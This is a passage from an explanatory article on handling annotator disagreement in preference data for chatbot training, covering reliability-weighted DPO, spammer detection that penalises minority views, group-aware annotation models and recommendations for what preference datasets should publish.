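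Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale another way, using only the preferences workers reported. Their model counted a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 points as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one, matching the strengths workers gave, so doubling every number would change the predictions. Given one pair of answers that provoked strong preferences both ways and one that did not, the model identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models could not identify such pairs, but were just as good at predicting which answer people preferred. Asking how strong each preference is adds only one question per vote, but 62% accuracy is far from reliable.

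A developer can use the spread of ratings to avoid divisive answers. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 2. The second is better on average, but the unhappiest tenth of people would rate it below −1.36, compared with −0.28 for the first. When Fang and colleagues selected answers using scores that penalise spread, a separate reward model rated the selected answers more highly. This method may favour bland answers, since it can pass over an answer that a minority strongly wants for one that nobody minds.

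### Weighting annotators by reliability

All these training methods count every annotator equally. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They treat each vote as a choice of A, B or a tie, and use a version of the Dawid–Skene method to estimate each annotator's reliability along with the true preference for each pair. They remove pairs whose most likely true preference is a tie.

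Each remaining pair then gets a weight in training. If H is the entropy of the votes for A and B, after weighting by reliability and leaving out ties, the weight is

½(tanh(1 − H) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. If five annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split has a weight of 0.51. A narrow majority therefore still counts for more than half as much as full agreement.

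Huang and colleagues combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, trained on MultiPref. Both benchmarks measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
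|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident pairs | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from inferring the preferences, and weighting pairs by agreement did little on its own. Removing the pairs on which annotators had said they were least confident gave about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard. Across two datasets, two chatbots and three training methods, the full method improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount.

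The results on HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret. The method raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 35.0% to 36.7%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training. HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute, which turned about 1,000 people into six "annotators". They argue that the six behaved differently enough for the substitute to be useful. However, HelpSteer2's makers asked a fourth and fifth person only when the first three disagreed. If the list follows the order of collection, the later positions contain only contested tasks and would look different even if everyone were equally reliable. The improvement in scores therefore probably didn't come from identifying the more reliable annotators.

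Reliability weighting can also remove pairs from the training data. A simple combination of the votes produced ties on 12% of the pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues' method produced ties on 29% of the pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and all of these were excluded from training. They regard this as removing ambiguous pairs that would hinder the model's training. If the ambiguous pairs are mostly about contested subjects, excluding them also reduces the training data on those subjects.

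### When the minority is consistent

The most serious objection to reliability weighting is that it can treat people with a minority view as bad workers. GLAD would do this to the 40 people who judged tweets by a different political standard. In preference data, someone who always prefers short answers may seem as unreliable as someone who isn't reading. Huang and colleagues reply that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and not meant as the one correct answer. But the calculation is the same either way, so the person who likes short answers still loses influence.

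*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores identify spammers or just dissenters. The researchers used two datasets whose makers had identified spammers by other checks. The chatbot safety ratings in DICES had 19 spammers among 123 people, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs had 40 among 207. The researchers ranked the workers by reliability using three common methods, then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked workers.

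In DICES, a requester who called nobody a spammer would classify 85% of the workers correctly. Two of the methods did better, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the workers, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. In the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. When the methods removed more than about 5% of workers, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine workers, and opinion usually looked more uniform than it was.

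The methods failed partly because they rely on spammers voting erratically. Most of the spammers voted much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their votes were less random than those of workers who thought about their answers. A worker who always ticks "no" in a dataset where "no" is the usual answer will agree with the majority most of the time and get a good score. Evidence other than the votes, such as the time spent on each task, may identify these workers more safely.

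One reply to the objection is to estimate reliability within groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a model in which each group of annotators has its own true label for every task. Attentive annotators give their group's label, while inattentive ones follow a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore counts as reliable.

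Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated votes from 150 people, 20% in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more tasks, older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and lost little accuracy for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of each person's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes each task has one correct label.

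The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, including that attentive members of a group always agree, which is not true of real groups. The requester also has to know which group each annotator belongs to and choose groups that match the disagreement. Age or political views may explain different judgements of a tweet, but people who like short chatbot answers might have nothing else in common. Ivey and colleagues suggest that requesters could instead group annotators by how they vote on the items, although it would then be harder to tell a small group with a shared view from a few people with the same bad habit.

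Capturing a small group's view also takes more votes. With five votes per task and a minority of 20% of workers, about a third of tasks will have no vote from the minority (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), and many others will have only one. The model can estimate the missing labels from similar tasks, but a requester who cares about the minority's view would do better to recruit more of its members.

### What a dataset should publish

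Whatever the requester decides, other people may want to decide differently. They can do so only if the dataset includes enough detail.

A published dataset should contain every vote on every task, not only the final label, because users can't recover a 6–4 split from a majority label. This includes the earlier votes on tasks that experts or a meeting later settled, all of which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* includes in its published data. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (2025) provides up to three people's individual preferences for each pair of responses, along with their reasons.

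Each vote should carry a code for the worker who cast it, so that researchers can study the workers without substitutes like the ones for HelpSteer2. The codes should be random, not the workers' account names, and publishers should be careful about adding personal details, since a few together can identify someone.

The documentation should give the exact rule for turning votes into labels, including how ties were handled, whether workers' votes were weighted and when vote collection stopped. Many papers leave this out. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers reported annotation between 2018 and 2025, sorts papers by how they resolved disagreement, using categories such as majority vote, expert adjudication and soft labels. Papers that describe no method go under "None", so a reader can't tell whether the researchers had no procedure or didn't report it.

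Finally, the publisher should list the tasks, votes and workers it removed, give the reasons, and report agreement before and after the removal. Ideally, it should also publish the removed material in a separate file, so that a developer who suspects that a filter went too far can restore a contested comparison without paying people to judge it again. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spammers and found only two that met their needs, because most publishers had deleted the spammers' answers or later lost them.
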